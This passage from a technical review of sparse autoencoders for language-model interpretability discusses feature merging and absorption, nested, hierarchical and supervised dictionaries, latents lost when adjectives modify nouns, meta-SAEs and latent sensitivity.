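SAEs also failed, mainly because many of their dictionary entries pointed in the wrong directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues find that the encoder adds to the problem, but when they kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the slower method, the results hardly improved. When they gave the slower method the true dictionary, it was about 97% accurate on new combinations, with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 concepts.

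Using the slower method to learn the dictionary as well worked for up to about 500 concepts. In that range, it was 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it learned poor dictionaries too.

On Gemma 2 2B, the slower method averaged 95.8% over eight text-classification tasks, compared with 95.6% for a probe on the hidden states and 94.6% for an SAE. These differences are small, and the tasks didn't withhold any combinations. No public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural text, so it is unknown how badly SAEs for language models handle an adjective and a noun that were never paired in their training data.

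### Combinations without an entry of their own

SAEs can also miss a combination that a model uses. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a two-layer transformer that looks up facts such as "Alice lives in Paris". For each fact, the first layer writes an address that combines the entity with the relation, and a separate payload that holds the answer. The second layer finds the matching address and retrieves its payload.

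A sum of an entity part and a relation part explained 99.8% of the variance in the address vectors. Linear probes decoded the address with 100% accuracy, and changing it made the model give the answer for a different fact. But sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same vectors had no clean latent for the joint address. The transformer still solved the task perfectly when it used the SAEs' reconstructions in place of the original vectors.

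The missing latent is not necessarily a flaw. If an address is a sum, the ideal dictionary has one latent for each entity and one for each relation, and a latent for the pair would be a merged entry. But the result does show that a dictionary may lack entries for some combinations the model uses.

How strongly a latent activates can also carry information. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* examines a transformer that represents the order of two items by their relative strengths, and finds latents whose activation varies with the order. If a language model represented noun order this way, "house boat" and "boat house" could activate the same latents to different degrees, and a list of active latents would not distinguish the two phrases.

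The opposite mistake is to have several entries for one concept. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls these entries "echo" features. If a model uses one vector for "clever" when it describes the subject and another when it describes the object, as in the tensor product scheme that McCoy and colleagues fitted, an SAE may learn a latent for each. Steering with one latent might then have a different effect from steering with the other.

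### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to prevent merging and absorption by changing the loss. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has to reconstruct each hidden state several times, using only its first m latents each time:

loss = Σ |x − x̂_m|² + a small auxiliary term

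For Gemma 2 2B, the values of m were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose the smallest group has 20 latents for ten colours and ten shapes. Twenty separate latents can reconstruct all 100 pairs, but 20 merged ones can represent only 20 pairs properly. Training therefore favours keeping colours and shapes separate in the small group. A later "red triangle" latent would then add nothing, and switching off "red" and "triangle" to make room for it would spoil the small group's reconstruction.

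With an average of 40 active latents per token, the results were as follows:

| | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The reduction in absorption is large for such a small loss in reconstruction, though training took about 50% longer.

The evidence on merging is less direct. Bussmann and colleagues measured how similar each latent's direction is to its nearest neighbour's, and found lower similarity in Matryoshka SAEs. Merging can raise this similarity because merged latents may share a part. "Red triangle" and "red circle", for example, would have a cosine of 0.5 if their parts were at right angles. But the measure can miss merging completely, since in the toy model of Anders and colleagues the merged latents, which lie along the diagonals, would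 score exactly the same as the true features.

The same problem affects some newer methods. *C²R* (2026) reports the lowest merging and absorption of the methods it compares, both in Gemma 2 2B and in a larger model, but it uses the same similarity measure to detect merging.

Martin-Linares and Ling found that Matryoshka latents were still redundant and inconsistent between training runs, so they retrained a Matryoshka SAE seven times, each time keeping the latents that contributed most to the language model's predictions. Only 197 latents were selected in both of the last two rounds. Unlike the ordinary loss, this selection accounts for what the language model uses, but a useful latent could still merge an adjective and a noun.

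### Hierarchical and supervised dictionaries

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds a concept hierarchy into the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each latent in a main dictionary has its own small SAE, which runs only when that latent is active and adds at most one sublatent, which represents a more specific concept. The design follows the geometry described by Park and colleagues, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what makes a dog a corgi.

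Some sublatents are modified concepts, such as "US airport" under "airport". A sublatent can be active only when its parent is, so it can't replace the parent. On Gemma 2 2B, hierarchical SAEs reconstructed hidden states better than ordinary ones and showed less absorption on the first-letter test. They also used more similar latents for translations of the same sentence. When the eight most active latents for an English version were compared with the eight for a French version, an average of 8.4 of the 16 were not shared, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary SAE.

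A hierarchy suits kinds of dog better than it suits adjectives, which apply to many nouns. The SAE might need one sublatent for "red" under "apple" and others under "car" and "hair". That would be appropriate if the model represents red hair and red cars differently, but wasteful if it uses the same "red" direction for both. Muchane and colleagues also added a penalty to encourage latents that combine freely, but they don't know how to measure whether it works. *Tree SAE* (2026) is a newer hierarchical design that is also meant to keep "red" and "triangle" separate.

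Supervised dictionaries avoid merging by fixing the entries in advance. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, tested one on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, using the vectors into which it converts written prompts. They gave each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", a block of ten numbers. A block is zero if the prompt doesn't mention the concept and otherwise has the same learned values in every prompt. They then fitted a decoder to about 1,500 prompts by minimising

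loss = |X − Wσ(Y)|

where X contains the prompts' vectors, Y the blocks and W the decoder. There is no sparsity penalty, because the researchers have already decided which blocks are zero.

El Harzli and colleagues tested new combinations by taking prompts that described a brown-haired, blue-eyed character and swapping in the block for blond hair. The training data had never included a blond, blue-eyed character in those scenes. They looked at more than 50 of the resulting images, and the hair colour was right in all of them. The edits sometimes changed other parts of the image, and the researchers acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case.

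This method assumes the additive hypothesis, because each concept always contributes the same vector. Its success suggests that a sum is good enough for hair colour in these prompts, but the method can't reveal an interaction because it has no term for one. *AlignSAE* (2025) is more flexible, reserving one latent in GPT-2 for each of a set of relations and leaving at least 10,000 others free to capture the rest. In a version for adjectives and nouns, the free latents could capture whatever the sum leaves out.

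### When an entry counts as basic

Bussmann and colleagues describe merging and absorption as problems that get worse as dictionaries grow. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that both problems should eventually go away, and their argument gives a criterion for deciding which entries are basic.

Peng and colleagues assume a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every vector is exactly a sum of at most K features from a fixed list. They also assume that the features' directions are distinct enough to tell apart, and that the features occur in every combination with freely varying strengths. They proved that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary of this kind can describe the vectors exactly with fewer than K active entries. A dictionary with fewer total entries would sometimes need at least 2K active at once.

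In the arithmetic above, one "red triangle" latent could replace two because "red" and "triangle" had equal strengths. A merged latent fixes the ratio between those strengths, so no finite number of merged latents can reproduce every ratio exactly with only one active at a time. Merging helps only if the ratio hardly varies, or if some error is acceptable in exchange for sparsity.

A person who saw a tree by a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". But describing a tree in a field would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and something like "nosidewalk". With a larger vocabulary, separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better. Similarly, Peng and colleagues proved that when a dictionary is too small to hold every feature, enlarging it recovers more of the basic features, starting with the most common, if the number of active entries is set appropriately. An entry that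 persists in every larger dictionary is therefore probably basic, and one that splits into parts was probably merged.

They tested this on two embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a close match in every larger one. General entries that disappeared sometimes came back. The table shows how often the best latent for words beginning with "a" was active on three groups of those words, in one of the models:

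| Dictionary size | Words in "ab-" | Words in "ap-" | Words in "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the mid-sized dictionary, the latent for "ab-" words mixed the directions for "ab-" and "a", while the largest dictionary had separate latents for the two. The dip at the middle size disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest one. Too strict a limit on active latents may therefore cause more merging than dictionary size does.

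Persistence is a useful but incomplete criterion. Peng and colleagues tested embeddings of whole texts, not the hidden states of a language model at a noun. The theory also can't separate two features that always occur together. And if every dictionary in the series has too strict a limit, a common pair such as "red apple" could stay merged in all of them.

A conjunction latent, even a persistent one, does not by itself show that a model stores the combination as a unit. A latent for "red apple" could just be the sum of the "red" and "apple" directions, in which case it reflects the SAE's loss more than the model. It would be better evidence if its direction had a component that neither part supplies, and if the model used that component. Researchers could check this by adapting the test that Chanin and colleagues ran on "short". They would remove the "red" and "apple" directions from the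 latent's direction, then see whether switching off what is left still changes what the model writes about red apples.

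## What happens to dictionary entries when an adjective is added to a noun

An SAE latent that stands for "shovel" should also be active on yellow shovels. Bolik and colleagues tested this on real phrases and found that adding a single adjective often switches off a large share of the latents that were active on the bare noun.

### The lost-latent rate

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so Bolik and colleagues expected "yellow shovel" to keep the latents of "shovel" and add those of "yellow". To test this, they wrote 200 chains of phrases. Each chain starts with a bare noun and adds as many as five compatible adjectives, mostly for properties like colour, size and condition. A chain might go from "shovel" to "yellow shovel" to "old yellow shovel". They put each phrase into the sentence "This is a ___." and recorded which latents were active on the noun.

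Their measure is the lost-latent rate:

R = |S₀ \ Sₖ| / |S₀|

S₀ is the set of latents active on the bare noun, and Sₖ is the set active on the noun after k adjectives are added. The rate is the fraction of latents in S₀ that are not in Sₖ, or |S₀ \ Sₖ| / |S₀|. If "shovel" activates 50 latents and 35 of them stay active in "yellow shovel", the rate is 15/50, or 30%. Latents that become active only when "yellow" is added don't affect the rate.

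The rate was typically between 20% and 60%, well above the near-zero rate expected. With one adjective, it rose through the layers and levelled off at around 50% in the deeper ones. Using five adjectives added roughly 20 percentage points, with smaller increases after the second adjective. The trends were broadly similar in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and five sizes of Gemma 3.

The GPT-2 results could not have matched the expectation, because the SAEs used were TopK SAEs. These keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents on each token, so any latent that "yellow" adds must replace another, as Bolik and colleagues acknowledge. The Gemma results are more informative because those SAEs have no fixed limit per token.

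### Where the lost latents go

A latent that is inactive at one layer may have been active at an earlier one. To check this, Bolik and colleagues took the SAE for the layer where a latent was missing and applied it to the same phrase's hidden states at every earlier layer. In the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower in early layers, which have few layers before them, and lower again in late ones. These figures are approximate, since an SAE can give misleading activations on layers it was not trained on.

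Bolik and colleagues also looked at how far the encoder's scores for the lost latents had fallen. A latent is active only if its score is above a threshold. A clearly negative score would suggest that something in the hidden state points against the latent, and a score near zero that the latent's direction is nearly absent. They counted a score as near zero if it lay between −θ and θ, where θ is the latent's own learned threshold or, for SAEs without one, 0.1.

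In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier had scores near zero on the noun, and few had negative ones. The other models varied:

| | Lost latents that had been active earlier | Their scores on the noun |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, all sizes | about 50–80% at the peak, in middle layers | mostly near zero |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 40% in all layers | more often near zero than negative |
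| GPT-2 Small | about 50–80% at the peak, in middle layers | mostly neither |
| Mistral 7B | about 80% in the few layers tested | almost all negative |

Some of this variation probably comes from the SAEs and not the models. GPT-2's TopK SAEs keep only the highest-scoring latents, so a latent can drop out even when its score is well above zero. That would explain why so few of GPT-2's lost latents fit either description. Mistral's SAE has no learned thresholds, and a window of 0.1 on either side of zero may be too narrow for the size of its scores.

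The near-zero category also mixes two very different cases. Suppose a latent's threshold is 1. If its score falls from 8 on "shovel" to 0.2 on "yellow shovel", the model has removed nearly all of whatever the latent measures. If the score falls from 1.1 to 0.9, it has hardly changed. The latent counts as lost and near zero in both cases.

### Counting latents or weighing them

Bolik and colleagues count each latent as on or off and do not report how strongly the lost ones had been active on the bare noun. A made-up example shows how much this could matter:

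| Latent | Activation on "shovel" | Activation on "yellow shovel" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 |

Two of the five latents are lost, so the lost-latent rate is 40%. But those two supplied only 2 of the 20 units of activation, or 10%.

The study also lacks a control in which the added words mean little or nothing. In "This is a yellow shovel", the noun comes one word later than in "This is a shovel" and no longer follows "a". Some latents may respond to these changes rather than to the added colour. When Bolik and colleagues compared each phrase with the one before it in the chain, the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. This fits the explanation above, because only the first adjective separates the noun from "a". They suggest instead that the first adjective changes the representation more than later ones do. A sentence like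 "This is, in fact, a shovel" would help to distinguish the two explanations, since it moves the noun without describing it.

The nearest thing to such a control is *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether latents stay active when a text is replaced by a paraphrase meant to preserve its meaning. In a GPT-2 SAE with 12,288 latents, rare latents (those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs) stayed active only 58.5% of the time, while latents active on at least half of all inputs stayed active 95.6% of the time.

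Huang and colleagues sorted the active latents by how far their scores were above the cutoff. Of those closest to it, 94.1% became inactive in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One latent had taken the last of the 128 available places with a score just 0.022 above the cutoff. In the paraphrase it ranked 155th and was inactive.

The two studies are not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues used only TopK SAEs and averaged the hidden states over each text, whereas Bolik and colleagues looked at a single noun. How often latents dropped out also depended on the model. In a small Qwen model, rare latents stayed active at least 93% of the time. Still, given these results, a lost-latent rate of 40% is not enough on its own to show that the adjective has changed the concept.

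### Interference, absorption and plain sums

Latents' directions are not exactly at right angles, so adding "yellow" could lower the score of an unrelated latent by accident. Bolik and colleagues tested this by adding up to 2,000 randomly chosen latent directions to the hidden state of the bare noun. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, adding them with positive weights caused losses about as large as those from real adjectives. But losses from the random directions did not tend to grow with depth, as losses from real adjectives do. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, the random additions caused heavy losses with either positive or negative weights.

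They conclude that interference may contribute but cannot be the whole explanation. The test is rough because they scaled each random addition to the same length as the hidden state, instead of matching it to the size of the change that a real adjective makes.

Absorption could also explain the lost latents, but the Gemma SAEs are nested dictionaries, which are meant to reduce absorption, and they lost latents in much the same way as the ordinary SAEs on other models. Bolik and colleagues take this as evidence that absorption is not the main cause. The argument is reasonable but indirect, because they never compared nested and ordinary SAEs on the same model. A more direct test would check whether the latents that become active on "yellow shovel" have directions that contain those of the lost latents.

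A plain sum can also lose latents, so the losses alone do not rule out the additive hypothesis. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 4, and its score is 5 on "shovel" and 8 on "bulldozer". Suppose also that "yellow" adds the same vector to every noun's hidden state, with no interaction between adjective and noun, and that this vector lowers the latent's score by 2. The score is then 3 on "yellow shovel", where the latent is inactive, and 6 on "yellow bulldozer", where it is still active.

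The scores themselves would be a better test. Because an encoder's score is a linear function of the hidden state, the additive hypothesis predicts that

score(red apple) − score(green apple) − score(red car) + score(green car) ≈ 0

for every latent. Bolik and colleagues computed scores like these for their phrases, but their chains were not designed as tables of adjectives and nouns.

Their toy model shows what an SAE does when the hidden state is a sum of known features. They trained SAEs on artificial vectors built this way and compared the latents active for a pair of features with those active for each feature alone. In a space of 50 dimensions, the overlap was mostly between 0.8 and 1, where 1 means the sets were identical. When narrow SAEs failed, they usually lost expected latents and rarely added unexpected ones. In a space of 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 features, the sets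 generally began to match once the SAE had about as many latents as there were features, and sometimes with fewer.

The features in this experiment were independent and equally strong, but features in real hidden states may not be. For instance, a model could represent the noun more weakly when an adjective is also present, which would push the noun's weakest latents below their thresholds.

### How much of a shovel people keep

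Bolik and colleagues describe their result as a mismatch between changes in SAE latents and human judgements of how much a concept has changed. But they relied on the intuition that a yellow shovel is fully a shovel, rather than collecting human judgements for their phrases.

That intuition is about whether the thing is a shovel, and people can keep the category while changing the properties they expect. They stop expecting a bird to migrate when it is a pet, and they become less sure that ducks have webbed feet when the ducks are Peruvian. An SAE that kept every noun latent after every adjective would therefore not match people either. Much of the human change is also a matter of degree, so if researchers counted a property as present only when its rating exceeded a cutoff, a modest drop in confidence would make some properties disappear completely.

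Even so, losing half the latents seems like too much for a change of colour, though whether it is depends on what those latents represent, which is largely unknown. Losing a latent for "digging tool" would be a real discrepancy, but a latent for a noun that directly follows "a" would have no human counterpart. Bolik and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the latents and then tested the labels. Labels for lost latents were slightly less accurate on average than labels for latents that stayed active, but the difference was small compared with the variation within each group.

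A proper comparison would need human ratings of the same properties for "shovel" and "yellow shovel", plus latents whose labels match those properties. It should also include phrases for which people report large changes, such as "toy shovel". If the model loses properties in the same pattern as people's ratings, more of the latents active for "shovel" should become inactive for "toy shovel" than for "yellow shovel".

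### Overlapping latents and typicality

Before studying adjectives, Bolik and colleagues tested whether sets of latents capture typicality better than hidden states do, using the same human ratings as Shani and colleagues. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on at least one. If "bird" and "robin" each activate 40 latents and share 20, their similarity is 20/60, or 0.33. A typical bird should share more latents with "bird" than an atypical one.

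In most categories, the overlap between the SAE latents for an item and those for the category's name had a correlation of around zero with human typicality rankings, across models, layers and SAEs. The SAE rankings agreed much better with rankings from the cosine similarity of the hidden states, which also match human typicality poorly. So the poor match seems to come mainly from the hidden states, or from comparing each item with the category's name, and not from the SAE. The overlap also gives weak and strong latents the same weight.

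The sets did carry information about categories. Bolik and colleagues grouped the items by similarity and scored the groups against the human categories on the same 0-to-1 scale as Shani and colleagues. These are the scores at the best layer, with the best SAE for each model:

| | Hidden states | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.463 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 |
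| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.444 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.304 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

The SAEs do slightly better in the three largest Gemma models, but the comparison is biased in their favor because it uses only the best of six SAEs for each Gemma model.

### Latents made of smaller parts

Counting lost latents treats each one as a basic unit. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that many are not. They trained a second, much smaller SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the latents in a first SAE. The meta-SAE has to rebuild each latent's direction from a few entries of its own, called meta-latents. The first SAE had 49,152 latents from GPT-2 Small, the meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, and about four of these were active for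 each latent. Some of the results were easy to read:

| Latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android operating system | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

To test the labels, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries partly consist of combinations of entries from smaller ones.

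If a noun's latents are combinations of simpler parts, the lost-latent rate could exaggerate how much content disappears. For example, "shovel" might activate a latent for metal tools, while "plastic shovel" activates one for plastic tools instead. The metal-tool latent is lost, but the new latent still contains the "tool" part. Researchers could check for this by splitting the lost and new latents with a meta-SAE and counting how many parts of the lost latents reappear in the new ones.

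However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The other 45% may be detail that the small dictionary could not capture, or it may include something specific to Einstein that "scientist", "German" and "famous" do not cover.

Larger dictionaries split old latents into finer ones, but they also capture information that smaller dictionaries miss. Leask and colleagues also moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. Some of the added latents duplicated what the smaller SAE already had and increased the error. Others reduced it by adding information the smaller SAE lacked. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for "make sure" that resembled nothing in a dictionary of 768. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic units, and they recommend choosing the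 size to suit the task.

This appears to conflict with Peng and colleagues' argument that basic entries persist as dictionaries grow. One possible reason is that the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues all averaged only about 35 to 44 active latents per token, though they ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. Peng and colleagues found that too strict a limit on active latents can cause merging at any dictionary size. Nobody seems to have repeated the meta-SAE experiment while letting the number of active latents grow with the dictionary.

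In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) tries to prevent such combinations by training the two SAEs together and penalising the main one whenever the meta-SAE can easily rebuild its latents. On GPT-2 Large, this reduced average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5% and improved automatic label scores by 7.6%, but raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. Both gains are modest, and only 51.6% of the matched latents had better labels. The penalised SAE used separate latents for "too" as in "too hot" and "too" as in "me too", which an ordinary SAE had combined.

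### Latents that are active together

Some latents can be interpreted only together with others. A post on the forum LessWrong by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom describes a search in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B for groups of latents that are active on the same tokens more often than expected by chance.

One group of latents in the Gemma model responds to the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One latent is active in every case, and others respond to "one of", "some of" and "all of". The group has no separate latent for "many of" or "almost all of". Both phrases activate the latents for "some of" and "all of", but the "some of" latent is stronger for "many of" and the "all of" latent is stronger for "almost all of". Only the relative strengths of the latents distinguish the two phrases. This is similar to modifying a noun, because "almost" modifies "all" and the result appears as a change in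 the relative strengths of latents that were already active.

Clarke and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 that looks like a duplicate of the "Tuesday" latent if judged only by the text that activates it most. It is also active alongside the latents for the other weekdays when the day's name has no space before it. On the token for "Friday" without a space, it is about as active as the "Friday" latent. A researcher who relied on the label "Tuesday" would conclude that the model had confused Friday with Tuesday.

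Groups like these became smaller and rarer in wider SAEs. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this is because larger SAEs have room for merged latents such as "red circle". If so, some of the combination visible in a small SAE reflects the SAE's size and not how the model represents a phrase. Most latents could still be understood one at a time. Clarke and colleagues searched by hand for groups that made sense, so their examples do not show how common such groups are.

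### Reading a dictionary in practice

Anyone who uses an SAE to explain how a model represents "yellow shovel" should compare all its active latents with those for "shovel", noting which appear and which vanish. They should also compare activation strengths and check how far the scores of the vanished latents fell. The loss of a barely active latent is unremarkable, because weak latents often disappear under a paraphrase.

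A latent's activation strength is also an imperfect guide to its importance. Zhang and Wang (2026) measured each latent's share of the total activation in hundreds of SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. The ten most frequently active latents accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. The latents with the largest shares tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant. An explanation that weights latents by strength therefore gives the most weight to some of the least reliable labels.

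Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, which doesn't show them the texts it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 latents with very good labels in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts. People judged a sample of the texts that did not activate the latent and rated 79% as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it.

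The same method would work for modified nouns. Before labelling a latent "shovel", a researcher could test it on yellow, broken, toy and imaginary shovels. If it is active only on the bare noun, the label is too broad. If it is active on toy shovels but not on yellow ones, the label is probably wrong. Some latents may have no correct fixed label. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents that are active on many tokens and seem to represent the main ideas of whatever text the model is processing.

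An inactive latent is poor evidence that a concept is missing. Its score may be just below the threshold, another latent may have absorbed the concept, or the dictionary may never have had an entry for it. This matters for safety work, where someone might monitor a latent for harmful requests and assume that the model has not represented a request as harmful whenever the latent is inactive. Tian and colleagues point out that if such a latent had low sensitivity, it would reveal only how the model handles the requests that activate it.

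A larger dictionary does not solve the problem. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million, and nested dictionaries also became less sensitive as they grew. The best number of latents to have active at once is less clear. Allowing more active latents made the average latent more reliable in Tian and colleagues' SAEs, but made rare latents less reliable in the TopK SAEs of Huang and colleagues. Until that is settled, it is safer to look for a concept directly in the hidden state, for example with a probe trained on both bare and modified nouns, before concluding that the adjective has removed it.
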